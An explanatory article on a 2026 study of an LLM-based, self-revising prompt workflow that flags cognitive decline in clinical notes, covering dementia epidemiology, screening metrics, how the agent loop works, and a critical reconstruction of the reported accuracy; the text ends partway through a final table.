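# The 2026 npj Digital Medicine study of an AI that flags cognitive decline in clinical notes

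## Why look for cognitive decline in clinical notes?

In January 2026, a team at Mass General Brigham, a network of hospitals and clinics in Massachusetts, published a study in *npj Digital Medicine* of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that searches doctors' notes for signs of cognitive decline. Jiazi Tian was the first author, and Hossein Estiri, who directs a clinical AI research group in the network, was the corresponding author. The system uses a language model, a program that processes and produces text, and five software agents that revise the model's instructions without human help. It flags patients whose notes suggest trouble with memory or thinking, because they may need a formal cognitive assessment. The network's press release, *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, gives the main results of the more realistic of two tests, in which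 a third of the patients had such signs in their records. The system flagged 62% of the patients with signs (its sensitivity) and did not flag 98% of the patients without them (its specificity).

Lidia Moura, a neurologist and co-lead author, described the system in Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* as a screening aid that helps clinicians decide whom to follow up. A flag is not a diagnosis, because several different conditions can cause one and only an examination can tell them apart. Nobody was using the system in patient care when the study came out.

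### What a flag can mean

The system searches for cognitive concerns, which are evidence in a patient's record of possible trouble with memory, thinking or related behaviour. The evidence can be as slight as a husband's remark at the end of a visit. An earlier Mass General Brigham project, *Development and Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Annotation Tool*, used a broad definition of impairment. Its annotators labelled a patient as impaired if the chart held any documented suspicion of decline, including worries that patients, relatives or clinicians had voiced in notes and phone logs, even if no diagnosis followed. Many such worries are unrelated to degenerative brain disease. The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* lists depression, untreated sleep apnoea, thyroid problems, vitamin deficiencies and the side effects of medicines among the other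 causes, and treatment can reverse some of these.

Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is measurable cognitive decline that leaves daily independence largely intact. *Measuring mild cognitive impairment using routinely collected health‐care data* (Kim, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual criteria: a concern about the person's cognition, impairment on objective testing in at least one area, preserved independence, and no dementia or delirium that explains the problem. Besides a cognitive concern, a diagnosis therefore requires a test result and an account of how the person manages at home, and routine records often lack both.

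Dementia is cognitive decline severe enough to interfere with independent daily life, whatever the cause. The most common cause is Alzheimer's disease, in which the proteins beta-amyloid and tau accumulate abnormally in the brain and nerve cells die. It accounts for an estimated 60% to 80% of dementia cases, according to the Alzheimer's Association, and begins 20 years or more before symptoms appear, so a person can have the disease for decades without having dementia. A person can also have dementia without Alzheimer's disease, even when the symptoms suggest it. The Association describes an autopsy study of 447 older people who apparently had Alzheimer's dementia when they died. About 15% had the brain changes of a different type of dementia, and only 3% had those of Alzheimer's disease alone. A program that has only the notes can hardly be expected to identify the cause when specialists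 who can examine the patient misjudge it this often.

### How many people have impairment, and how many know

The best estimates of how common cognitive decline is come from surveys that test everyone in a sample, whether or not a doctor has noticed a problem. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment in the US*, Manly, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave a national sample of 3,496 people aged 65 or over about an hour of cognitive tests at home, and asked a relative or friend about their daily functioning. They counted a person as having dementia if the scores were far below those of comparable people in at least two of five areas of cognition and the relative or friend also reported trouble with everyday functioning. They estimated that 10% of older Americans had dementia in 2016 and another 22% had mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Dementia rose from 3% of people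 in their late sixties to 35% of those aged 90 or over, while MCI stayed between 20% and 27% in every age band.

Newer data give lower figures. Lee, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence, risk factors, and racial disparities in probable and possible dementia*, analysed a 2023 survey of 7,574 people aged 65 or over living independently. They found probable dementia in 7.8% and possible dementia, a category close to MCI, in 7.2%. Much of the gap in the milder category probably comes from the definitions, since Lee and colleagues required impairment in exactly one of three areas. The Alzheimer's Association, using a long-running study in Chicago, estimates that 7.4 million older Americans, or 11%, have dementia that looks like Alzheimer's. That is more than Manly and colleagues found for all types of dementia, which shows how much these numbers depend on method. About one older person in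 ten has dementia, while estimates for MCI range from under one in ten to more than one in five.

The share of dementia that goes undiagnosed is hard to measure. *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults* (Aliberti, Avelino‐Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 45.1% of older Americans with dementia in 2016 had no diagnosis, but it relied on what the person or a relative told the interviewer. *The Undoing of a Diagnosis* (Qian and Chen, 2025) compared interviews from the same national survey programme with insurance claims, and found that 41% of people with probable dementia and a recorded diagnosis did not report having one. Some of the people counted as undiagnosed in the first study had presumably been diagnosed but had forgotten, kept it to themselves or never been told.

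By contrast, doctors recorded dementia about 10% more often than expected between 2017 and 2019 among people aged 65 and over in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia* (Mattke, Jun and colleagues, 2023), which the drug company Genentech funded, compared the diagnoses in that whole population's insurance claims with the number that survey data would predict. Doctors could still have missed cases, because the study compared totals, and a wrong diagnosis in one patient can offset a missed one in another. The results also differed widely between groups, with recorded dementia 37% above the expected level in non-Hispanic White people, but only 70% of the expected level in Black people and 76% in Hispanic people.

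The evidence consistently suggests that MCI is underdiagnosed. Mattke and colleagues calculated that 7.4 million of 8 million expected cases, or 92%, had no diagnosis in the claims. *MCI is underdiagnosed among Medicare beneficiaries in the United States* (Couch, Ugoh and colleagues, 2025) followed people whose test results in a national survey were consistent with MCI, and found the diagnosis in the claims of only 10.6%. The case for searching notes is therefore strongest at the mild stage, which is also when patients can still qualify for the newest Alzheimer's drugs.

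### Why doctors miss cases

The most obvious reason is that primary care clinicians have little time for memory tests. Tweardy, Yoder and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undiagnosed dementia using medicare claims data*, say that giving and interpreting a standard memory test takes 15 to 20 minutes, longer than an average primary care visit. They work for a company developing an alternative, so they have a stake in this claim. Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, likewise argue that tests that a clinician must carry out are hard to sustain in primary care. Training also matters. In an Alzheimer's Association survey, 39% of primary care clinicians said they were never, or only sometimes, comfortable diagnosing dementia.

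A doctor who is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist, but often there is none nearby. In the same survey, 55% of primary care clinicians, and 71% of those in rural areas, reported too few dementia specialists in their area. In 2021 the United States had 7,454 geriatricians, doctors who specialise in the care of older people, but the Association estimates that the country needed at least 23,953.

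Patients and families also shape what a doctor hears. Aliberti and colleagues found memory complaints in 81% of Americans with diagnosed dementia but in only 61% of those without a diagnosis. Couch and colleagues found that people who went to the doctor alone were less likely to have an MCI diagnosis, though the link disappeared in their fullest statistical model, perhaps because so few people in the sample had a diagnosis. Qian and Chen name stigma as one possible barrier to recognition, but the evidence is indirect. Among people who answered the survey for themselves, 66% of those with a dementia diagnosis did not mention it, compared with 39% of those with a diabetes diagnosis. Shame could explain the difference, but so could forgetting or a doctor's failure to explain the diagnosis.

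Even when a doctor notices signs of cognitive decline, they may never be recorded as a diagnosis code, the standard label that hospitals and insurers use for billing and counting patients. MCI has its own code, but Massachusetts General Hospital's *Natural Language Processing Improves the Speed, Reliability of Determining Cognitive Status* reports that clinicians who write about a patient's impairment often don't formally diagnose it, refer the patient to a specialist or prescribe a drug for it. In such cases, the free text of the notes is the only record of the observation.

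An invented note from a routine visit shows how this can happen:

> Missed last appointment, thought it was next week. Blood pressure high again. Daughter says patient has asked about the same electricity bill four or five times. Pill box still half full from last week; not sure which tablets are for mornings. Refilled, return in six weeks.

The doctor has diagnosed only high blood pressure, and the visit is likely to produce only that code. Yet the Alzheimer's Association lists missed appointments, irregular use of medicines and loss of control over a chronic disease among the subtle signs of cognitive impairment, and repeated questions among the common early signs of Alzheimer's dementia. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, such as a misread letter or a change of tablets the week before. Together they would justify a few questions about the woman's memory, but a busy doctor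 who sees her for blood pressure may not connect them, especially if the three remarks are spread over a year of visits.

Finding such remarks by hand is slow. *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Amariglio and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 15,750 older people from the year before their first recorded memory test, on which they scored normally. The study came from the same hospital network as Tian's and shares two of its authors. About 14% of the people had at least one documented cognitive concern, but these concerns appeared in only about 7,400 of 605,177 notes, or 1.2%. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* describes clinical notes as long and disorganised, padded with templates and text that clinicians have copied from one visit to the next.

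### Language models and prompts

Older programs for reading notes search for words and phrases that a person has listed in advance. A search for "memory" or "dementia" would find nothing in the invented note, and a crude search would wrongly flag a note saying the patient "denies memory problems". A language model instead learns statistical relationships between words from a very large amount of text. Given a new piece of text, it calculates which words are likely to follow and builds its answer from them. The system in the study uses Llama 3.1, a Meta model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

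To have such a model sort notes, a user gives it the note with a prompt, the written instructions for the task, and asks for a fixed answer such as "yes" or "no". The answer depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the note. If the prompt asks whether the invented note *documents cognitive impairment*, the model will likely answer no, since nobody has tested the woman or described her as impaired. If it asks for *any direct or indirect sign of trouble with memory or thinking*, the model will likely answer yes, because this prompt requires weaker evidence.

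Smaller changes to the prompt can matter too. A person may read "sign of decline" and "evidence of decline" as the same thing, but the model gives slightly different probabilities to "yes" and "no" for each. This makes no difference when a note describes a patient with advanced dementia, because "yes" is far more likely under either wording. But when the two answers are almost equally likely, as they are for many notes on early cognitive decline, a single word can be enough to change the result. Rewriting the prompt is an easy way to change what a system flags because the model itself stays the same, but somebody still has to find out whether the new wording is better.

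### How to measure whether the flags are right

Scoring the system requires a reference label for each patient. In Tian's study, clinicians assigned these labels by reviewing the charts. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 patients, 100 of whom the reviewers judged to have a cognitive concern.

| | Concern present | No concern | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
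| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of the group that has the condition, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. *Positive predictive value*, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 of 125, or 64%. A doctor who receives a flag cares most about this last figure because it is the chance that the flag is right.

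Positive predictive value changes with prevalence, even if the system stays the same. If the number of true cases in the table rises from 100 to 500, with sensitivity still at 80% and specificity at 95%, the system flags 400 patients correctly and 25 wrongly, so 94% of its flags are right instead of 64%. Results from a test group with many cases can therefore make a system's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in an ordinary clinic.

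The *F1 score* combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × positive predictive value) ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

For the table, the harmonic mean is 2 × (0.80 × 0.64) ÷ (0.80 + 0.64), or about 0.71. It lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a system cannot get a high score by flagging everybody when true cases are rare. The formula leaves out the 855 patients the system correctly did not flag.

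All of these figures also depend on who decided what counts as a true case. In *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment*, reviewers identified 45 primary care patients as impaired from their records. A program that used diagnosis codes and dementia drugs flagged 36 patients, including 27 of those 45, for a sensitivity of 60%. Kim and colleagues cite a much lower result from another group of patients, where researchers checked codes against cognitive testing or a relative's report. The codes caught 17% of people with either dementia or milder impairment, and 3% of those with milder impairment alone. The two studies differ in their programs and populations, and also in how they identified true cases. Chart reviewers can find only impairment that left some trace in the chart, so they count a patient whose memory trouble nobody wrote down as healthy.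 Likewise, the 62% in Tian's study is a share of the cases that clinicians could find in the records, not of all the patients with cognitive decline.

Within those limits, the measures show how changing the prompt affects the results. Wang and colleagues first wrote a prompt meant to make a small medical language model miss as few concerns as possible. The model caught 97.8% of the passages that contained a concern, but only 64.7% of the passages it flagged actually contained one. Stricter wording raised the positive predictive value and lowered the sensitivity, and the model still sometimes reported concerns that were not in the text.

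## How does the system revise its own instructions?

Wang and colleagues adjusted their prompt by hand. Tian's team built an open-source program, Pythia, to adjust prompts automatically. Pythia tests a prompt on patients whose charts clinicians have already labelled. A language model then explains the mistakes and rewrites the prompt to avoid them, and Pythia tests the new version.

Members of the team describe the steps in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, February 2026). They used Pythia to look for three symptoms (brain fog, chest pain and shortness of breath) in 400 clinical notes. Some of their settings differ from those of the original study, and others may too. They used a larger version of Llama 3.1, gave the program one note per patient instead of several, and began with prompts that contained only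 the name of the symptom.

### The five agents

An agent here is a call to a language model with fixed instructions for one role. The same model plays all five roles; only its instructions and the text it receives differ.

| Agent | What it receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | The prompt and a patient's notes | A yes or no answer |
| Sensitivity improver | A case that the specialist missed | The signs that the specialist overlooked |
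| Specificity improver | A false alarm | The evidence against a flag |
| Sensitivity summarizer | Explanations of missed cases and the current prompt | A prompt that covers more signs |
| Specificity summarizer | Explanations of false alarms and the current prompt | A prompt with stricter criteria |

The agents do not decide among themselves whose turn it is. Ordinary program code does that, using the test results.

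### One round of revision

The loop runs on the refinement set, a group of labelled patients that the team uses only to improve the prompt. In Tian's study, half of these patients had a cognitive concern. Each round has five steps:

1. The specialist classifies every case in the refinement set.
2. The program compares the answers with the reference labels and computes sensitivity and specificity.
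3. If both measures have reached the targets that the user chose, the loop stops. Otherwise the program works on the measure that is below its target. If both are below, it starts with sensitivity.
4. To raise sensitivity, the sensitivity improver explains each missed case. To raise specificity, the specificity improver explains each false alarm. The program keeps only the explanations with useful content.
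5. The matching summarizer combines the explanations and rewrites the prompt, and the next round begins.

Cagan and colleagues set a limit of seven rounds in case the prompt never reached its targets. They write the fifth step as:

P(t+1) = g(C, P(t), S)

P(t) is the prompt in round t, and P(t+1) is the one for the next round. C is the set of explanations for one type of mistake, either missed cases or false alarms. S is the "standard operating procedure", a text that the specialist and the summarizers receive along with the prompt. The function g stands for the summarizer, a language model asked to rewrite some text, so it is not an exact calculation.

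S has no round number because it stays the same while the prompt changes. Keeping the two separate can stop a program from rewriting rules that people have agreed on. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) describes a similar separation in a system that selects studies for research reviews. The reviewers' criteria for including a study were fixed, and the optimizer could change only the instructions for applying them. A hospital could put its definition of a cognitive concern in S and let the summarizers revise only the advice for recognizing one.

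### A missed case in three prompts

Take the woman in the invented note, who kept asking about the same electricity bill. Suppose that clinicians labelled her as having a cognitive concern, and that she is one of 100 patients in a refinement set, 50 with a concern and 50 without. The user has set both targets at 90%. The first prompt is:

> Answer yes if the notes document cognitive impairment. Otherwise answer no.

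The specialist answers no for this woman. Across the whole set, it flags 35 of the 50 patients with a concern and 2 of the 50 without. Specificity is 96%, but sensitivity is only 70%, so the program sends the 15 missed cases to the sensitivity improver. For the woman, the improver might write:

> The notes give no diagnosis, but they describe repeated questions about one bill, a missed appointment and confusion over tablets. Together these suggest trouble with memory.

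The sensitivity summarizer receives this explanation along with those for the other missed patients, some of whom had trouble finding words or had relatives who were worried about them. It writes the second prompt:

> Answer yes if the notes document cognitive impairment or describe possible signs of it, such as repeated questions, trouble finding words, missed appointments, confusion over medicines or a relative's worry about memory. Otherwise answer no. A yes does not require a diagnosis or test result.

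The specialist now classifies all 100 patients again. It flags 46 of the 50 with a concern, including the woman, but also 9 of the 50 without. One of the false alarms is a man who missed an appointment because his car broke down. Specificity has fallen to 82%, so the specificity improver explains the nine false alarms, and the specificity summarizer adds two sentences to the prompt:

> Do not count a missed appointment or a mistake with medicines if the notes give an ordinary reason for it. Do not answer yes if a missed appointment is the only sign.

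With this third prompt, the specialist flags 45 patients with a concern and 4 without. Both measures have reached 90%, and the loop stops.

| Prompt | Correct flags (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 35 | 2 | 70% | 96% | 0.80 |
| Second | 46 | 9 | 92% | 82% | 0.88 |
| Third | 45 | 4 | 90% | 92% | 0.91 |

The third prompt still flags the woman because she has several signs, none of them explained in the note. But its stricter wording misses one patient whom the second prompt caught. The three rounds produce only a longer set of instructions in plain English, which a clinician can read and object to.

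### When a rewrite makes things worse

An improver's explanation of an error may be wrong. A language model asked why an answer was wrong will write a plausible reason, but it has no record of the calculation that produced the answer. Even a correct explanation may lead to wording that changes the answers in the wrong cases. Cagan and colleagues accept that a rewritten prompt may not shift the specialist's answers in the intended direction. The program therefore has to judge each new prompt by its results.

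If a prompt's F1 score is lower than the previous prompt's, the program returns to the previous one. It also shows the summarizer the failed version as an example of what to avoid:

P(t+1) = g(C, P(t−1), S, P(t)fail)

If the second prompt in the example had asked the specialist to flag any forgetfulness, the specialist might have flagged all 50 patients with a concern and 30 of the 50 without one. Sensitivity would then have been 100%, but F1 would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.77, so the program would have gone back to the first prompt and tried a different revision.

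These comparisons are only useful if the specialist answers consistently. Cagan and colleagues therefore set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. The model then always picks the most likely next word, so a change in the score should come from the new prompt rather than chance.

After the last round, the program chooses the prompt with the highest F1 score on the refinement set from all those it has tried. Cagan and colleagues describe this rule as part of Pythia's design, but also as the job of an extra "selector agent" that they added to make the results more stable, so the original study may not have used it. The chosen prompt is then tested on the validation set, a separate group of patients not used in the revisions. This test is needed because a prompt can become fitted to peculiarities of the refinement set, and further revision sometimes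 worsened Pythia's results on new notes.

### Only the specialist classifies patients

In Mass General Brigham's press release, Hossein Estiri called the system a "digital clinical team" whose agents criticise each other as clinicians would in a case conference. Live Science wrote that the agents review one another's work, and Fierce Healthcare's *Study* described them as "debating". Readers could easily conclude from these descriptions that five agents discuss each patient and agree on an answer.

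In the design that Cagan and colleagues describe, only the specialist classifies notes. The other four agents improve the prompt, starting from the specialist's known mistakes. The program can identify a mistake only by comparing the specialist's answer with a reference label. A new patient has no reference label, so the four agents cannot work on that case, and the patient gets one answer from the specialist using the finished prompt.

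During refinement, the improvers explain the specialist's mistakes, but no agent checks the improvers or the summarizers. The only check on their work is the test of the new prompt in the next round. The agents are also all the same model, so they are not independent in the way five doctors would be. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that systems with several agents can repeat the same reasoning and errors. An improver has an advantage over the specialist because it knows what the answer should have been. But if the model has never learned that a certain drug treats dementia, it will probably overlook that drug in both roles.

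The system works much more like a clinical team when it develops its prompt than when it reaches a decision about a patient, so a doctor should not treat a flag as the consensus of a panel.

### What "autonomous" covers

Mass General Brigham says the system needs no human intervention or prompting after deployment. According to TechTarget's *How a multi-agent AI system can help identify cognitive decline*, it would screen notes automatically, without an order or form from a clinician. During the refinement stage, too, nobody edits the prompt between rounds. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), an account by Estiri's research group, says the agents continue until they meet the performance targets, "all without human intervention".

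People still have to set up the loop. They choose the model and the targets, write the instructions that define each agent's role, and supply the starting prompt and the standard operating procedure. Most of this takes modest work, and a hospital could copy it from Pythia.

The clinicians' labels are much more expensive, and the loop cannot run without them. Pythia uses them to find the specialist's mistakes, compute the scores and choose the final prompt. Live Science reports that Tian's team took its notes from a hospital registry whose charts clinicians had already reviewed. The study covered more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients. A hospital without such a registry would have to pay clinicians to review the charts.

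Pythia can revise the prompt without a human, but customising the system with it takes labelled cases. Estiri told Fierce Healthcare that the system was much cheaper "because you don't need a human", though he said in the same interview that each health system would need to customise it for its own patients. Cagan and colleagues write that Pythia needed only a single term, such as "brain fog", as input, but it also needed 200 labelled notes to learn from, and the team used another 200 to test the result.

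Mistakes in the labels can end up in the prompt because no agent in the loop checks whether the labels are correct. Suppose the reviewers had overlooked the signs in the woman's chart and labelled her as having no concern. A flag for her would then count as a false alarm, and the specificity improver would produce reasons for ignoring repeated questions about a bill. If the summarizer followed this advice, the prompt would get worse at finding patients like her while its score against the labels improved.

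People also remain responsible for what happens after the system flags cognitive decline. "At the end of the day, decisions have to be made by humans," Estiri told TechTarget.

### Is the system "agentic"?

The study's title calls the method an "agentic workflow", but there is no agreed definition of "agentic". *Building effective agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, applies the term to both workflows, in which code written in advance determines the order of the steps, and agents, in which the model decides what to do next. By this definition, Pythia is an agentic system of the workflow kind, and its five "agents" are parts of that workflow. It closely resembles a pattern that Anthropic calls evaluator-optimizer, in which one model call produces a response and another criticises it, repeatedly.

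Baydili and colleagues set a stricter standard. They define an agentic system as one that pursues a goal by planning, keeping track of context, choosing tools or actions, and adapting to what it finds. They say that several agents or a series of model calls are not enough. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, also looks for planning, tool use and adaptation to intermediate results, but considers memory optional.

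Pythia meets part of this standard. It has a goal, its next step depends on the latest test results, and it carries a failed prompt forward as a warning. However, a fixed rule determines that step, and none of the five agents plans or selects tools. The finished screening system meets even less of the standard, since it applies the same prompt to every patient's notes.

Baydili and colleagues argue that an agentic system should be compared with the strongest simpler workflow that can do the same task. For Pythia, that could be a single model call that reads all the specialist's mistakes and rewrites the prompt. If Pythia beat a prompt written by people, that would not show that five roles are better than two. Jiazi Tian argued for the design in an interview with TechTarget, saying that dividing the problem lets the team define what each agent is responsible for and see how it refines the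 prompt. This helps anyone checking the system, whether or not the division also makes it more accurate.

### The expert-driven workflow

At the start of the project, clinicians repeatedly adjusted the instructions for language models. The researchers told TechTarget that this was hard to do on a large scale and gave inconsistent results. The study kept a version of this approach, the expert-driven workflow, as its comparison. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) describes it as repeated refinement of prompts across three language models.

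A neurologist who revises a prompt may recognise a doubtful label, know which signs matter in patients unlike those in the refinement set, or decline to add a rule that fits only one odd case. Pythia's agents cannot do these things, but they can write an explanation for every mistake in every round, which would tire a person, and can start again whenever the task or the model changes. With Cagan and colleagues' settings, seven rounds on 200 notes would mean reading and classifying a note 1,400 times, before counting any explanations.

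On the refinement set, the agents did "outperform human prompt engineering", in the words of CLAI's headline, but the expert-driven workflow had the higher F1 score on the validation set. The stronger argument for automatic revision is that it saves experts' time.

### A small model on the hospital's own computers

CLAI says the whole system runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to text. Fierce Healthcare reported that the agents also used Med42, a medical language model, but the research group's own description is probably more reliable. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without sending text to Meta.

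The main attraction for hospitals is privacy. The system can refine its prompt and screen patients without an outside service, so sensitive clinical notes stay behind the hospital's firewall.

The model's size also affects which hospitals can use it. Estiri told Fierce Healthcare that the team wanted hospitals with few resources to be able to run the system, and that a good laptop would be enough, without specialised Nvidia processors. This is plausible because 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common storage format, and compressed versions need less. The 70-billion-parameter version that Cagan and colleagues used would take up 140 gigabytes in the same format. They also ran it locally, but their results do not show what a laptop-sized model can do.

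Pythia lets the user choose the model, so a hospital could replace Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, with a newer one. The hospital should then run the loop again, because all five agents use the model that will read the notes, and the revisions address that model's particular mistakes. Instructions that stop one model from missing relatives' remarks might cause another to flag far too many patients.

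### Other programs that rewrite prompts

Pythia is a type of program called an automatic prompt optimizer. *promptolution* (2025) describes these programs as a lightweight alternative to fine-tuning, which changes a model's parameters through further training and takes more data and money. An optimizer changes only the text that goes into the model, so it can often work with commercial models whose parameters are secret.

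Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) had already used the basic loop in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. A language model described the flaws in a prompt that could have caused a group of errors, then edited the prompt to fix them. Their tasks included detecting hate speech and fake news, and they measured success with F1, as Pythia's designers did. Cagan and colleagues list this work among methods that train models and need extensive computing and large datasets. That seems mistaken, because Pryzant and colleagues trained no model and revised only the prompt, as Pythia does.

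Pryzant and colleagues' program kept several promising prompts at each step, whereas Pythia works on one at a time, though it can return to its previous prompt after a failure. On three tasks, their program had F1 scores of 0.85, 0.67 and 0.88 when it kept several prompts, compared with 0.82, 0.63 and 0.85 when it followed a single line of revisions. Pythia may therefore miss some better prompts, but the gains were small and came from short texts and a much older model.

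GEPA, a newer optimizer (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, *GEPA*, 2025), takes this idea further by keeping a pool of prompts that includes any that do best on some examples, even if their average score is lower. For clinical notes, one prompt in the pool might be good at recognising relatives' worries and another at spotting confusion over medicines. GEPA can build on either or combine them. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model about the size of the one in Tian's study, GEPA did 6% better on average than a method that retrains the model, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. None of the tasks involved finding illness in clinical notes. In August 2026, the GEPA project page listed more than 50 uses in working products, at companies including Shopify, Databricks and OpenAI.

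GEPA can also use written explanations from the people who graded the examples. This would suit clinical work, where reviewers usually have a reason for how they label a chart. Pythia's improver has to infer that reason from the note and the correct answer, and it may be wrong. A sentence from the reviewer, such as "daughter reports repeated questions", would remove much of the guesswork but add to the cost of labelling.

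Researchers had tried automatic prompt optimization on medical records before Tian's study came out. In *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Bogireddy, Majeedi and colleagues (2025) used a tool called DSPy to search for prompts that would help a model answer questions from health records. Their system found the relevant sentences in one stage and wrote an answer citing them in another. It came second in a research competition. CLAI calls the Mass General Brigham system the first fully autonomous agentic workflow for clinical AI, but the hospital's own release calls it only one of the first, which is easier to defend.

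## How accurate was it?

Tian's system found 91% of the patients with a cognitive concern in the refinement set, which the agents had used to revise the prompt, but only 62% in the validation set. These scores come from Mass General Brigham's release, CLAI's account and reports by HealthDay (2026), Live Science, Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget.

### The two tests

The 200 patients all came from one hospital network and had an average of over 16 notes each. The notes spanned three years, according to Live Science, and included clinic visits, progress notes and discharge summaries. Fierce Healthcare reports that the clinicians who labelled the patients had the complete medical records, while the system had only the notes, so a label could rely on evidence the system never received.

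The team meant the mix of patients in the validation set to resemble ordinary care.

| | Refinement set | Validation set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with a concern | 50% | 33% |
| Agentic workflow: sensitivity | 91% | 62% |
| Agentic workflow: specificity | about 95% | 98% |
| Agentic workflow: F1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Expert-driven workflow: F1 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The 95% in the table is calculated from the other scores. An F1 of 0.93 with a sensitivity of 91% implies a positive predictive value of about 95%. In a group where half the patients have a cognitive concern, that means about five false alarms for every 100 patients without one.

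Only the validation scores estimate how the system would perform on new patients, but the validation notes came from the same three-year collection as the refinement notes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of test internal validation. An external validation would use patients from another place, period or setting. Karin Verspoor, a health technology researcher at RMIT University who did not work on the study, told Live Science that the system might not be as accurate at hospitals that document care differently.

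### How many patients the percentages represent

HealthDay reports that a second expert reviewed 16 false negatives, patients with a concern whom the system had missed, and Fierce Healthcare places them in the validation set. If those 16 were all the misses, the other scores are enough to reconstruct the results:

1. The system missed 38% of the patients with a concern. Since 16 is 38% of 42, there were about 42 such patients, and the system found 26. With 41 or 43 patients, the sensitivity would round to 61% or 63%.
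2. F1 can also be written as twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same number plus the missed cases and the false alarms. Here that is 52 ÷ (52 + 16 + false alarms). Two false alarms give the reported 0.74, while one would give 0.75 and three would give 0.73.
3. If the 42 patients were 33% of the set, it had about 127 patients, including 85 without a concern.

| Reconstructed counts | Concern present | No concern | Total |
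|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 83 | 99 |
| Total | 42 | 85 | 127 |

The reported specificity can be used to check these counts, because none of the three steps used it. By these counts, the system did not flag 83 of the 85 patients without a concern, or 98%, which matches the specificity the hospital reported. The true counts could still differ slightly, because the calculation starts from rounded figures.

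With so few patients, chance could have affected the results considerably. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. By the Wilson method, a standard formula, the interval for sensitivity is about 47% to 75%. For specificity, it is about 92% to 99%, or between one and eight false alarms for every 100 patients without a concern. The specificity estimate depends on just two patients whom the system wrongly flagged.

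These intervals account only for chance in which patients were sampled, not for the risk that notes at another hospital are harder to read or that its clinicians would label the same charts differently.

### The agents against the experts

The agents' prompt scored 0.06 higher in F1 than the experts' prompt on the refinement set, but 0.07 lower on the validation set. HealthDay describes the two validation scores as "comparable", and the gap may be due to chance. The agents' validation score depends on only 44 patients: 26 correctly flagged, 16 missed and two falsely flagged. Its rough 95% interval is 0.61 to 0.84, which includes the experts' 0.81. However, both workflows presumably classified the same patients, so a fairer comparison would look at the patients on whom they disagreed. If the experts' prompt classified nearly all of those correctly, its lead would be more convincing than the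 interval suggests.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the system achieved "over 90% of expert-level accuracy", which fits the ratio of the two validation F1 scores (0.74 ÷ 0.81 = 0.91). The "expert" score came from a set of language models following prompts that people had refined, not from doctors reading charts. The ratio also does not show how accurate either workflow was, since it would be the same for scores of 0.37 and 0.405, when neither would be much use.

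An F1 score also doesn't show whether a workflow's mistakes are mostly missed patients or false alarms. In the reconstructed validation set, the experts' score of 0.81 could mean that their prompt found 30 of the 42 patients with a concern and raised two false alarms, or that it found 34 and raised eight. A clinic looking for missed cases might prefer the second result, while one with a long waiting list for assessments might prefer the first.

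Van Calster and colleagues object to F1 more generally because it leaves out the patients a system correctly does not flag and changes depending on which answer counts as positive. With the reconstructed counts, the agentic workflow scores 0.74 for identifying patients with a concern but about 0.90 for identifying patients without one, based on the same answers. F1 also depends on prevalence, so a program that flagged everybody would score 0.67 on the refinement set and about 0.50 on the validation set.

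The journal version of that guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), judges 32 measures by two criteria. First, a model whose probabilities are correct should get the best expected score. Second, the measure should either describe only statistical performance or properly weigh the harm of each kind of error. F1 was the only measure that failed both. The first criterion applies less directly to Pythia's specialist, which answers yes or no, because the guidance concerns models that estimate a probability for each patient. The second matters here because F1 gives a missed patient and a false alarm the same weight, which few doctors would do.

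### What a flag would mean in other groups

In the reconstructed validation set, 26 of the 28 flags were right, a positive predictive value of 93%.

That figure would be lower in a group where fewer people have a concern. The table applies the reported sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 98% to 1,000 people at three levels of prevalence. Its last column shows how much the figure depends on the specificity, which is uncertain.

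| Prevalence | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Range if specificity is 92% to 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 33% | 205 | 125 | 13 | 94% | 79% to 97% |
| 10% | 62 | 38 | 18 | 78% | 46% to 87% |
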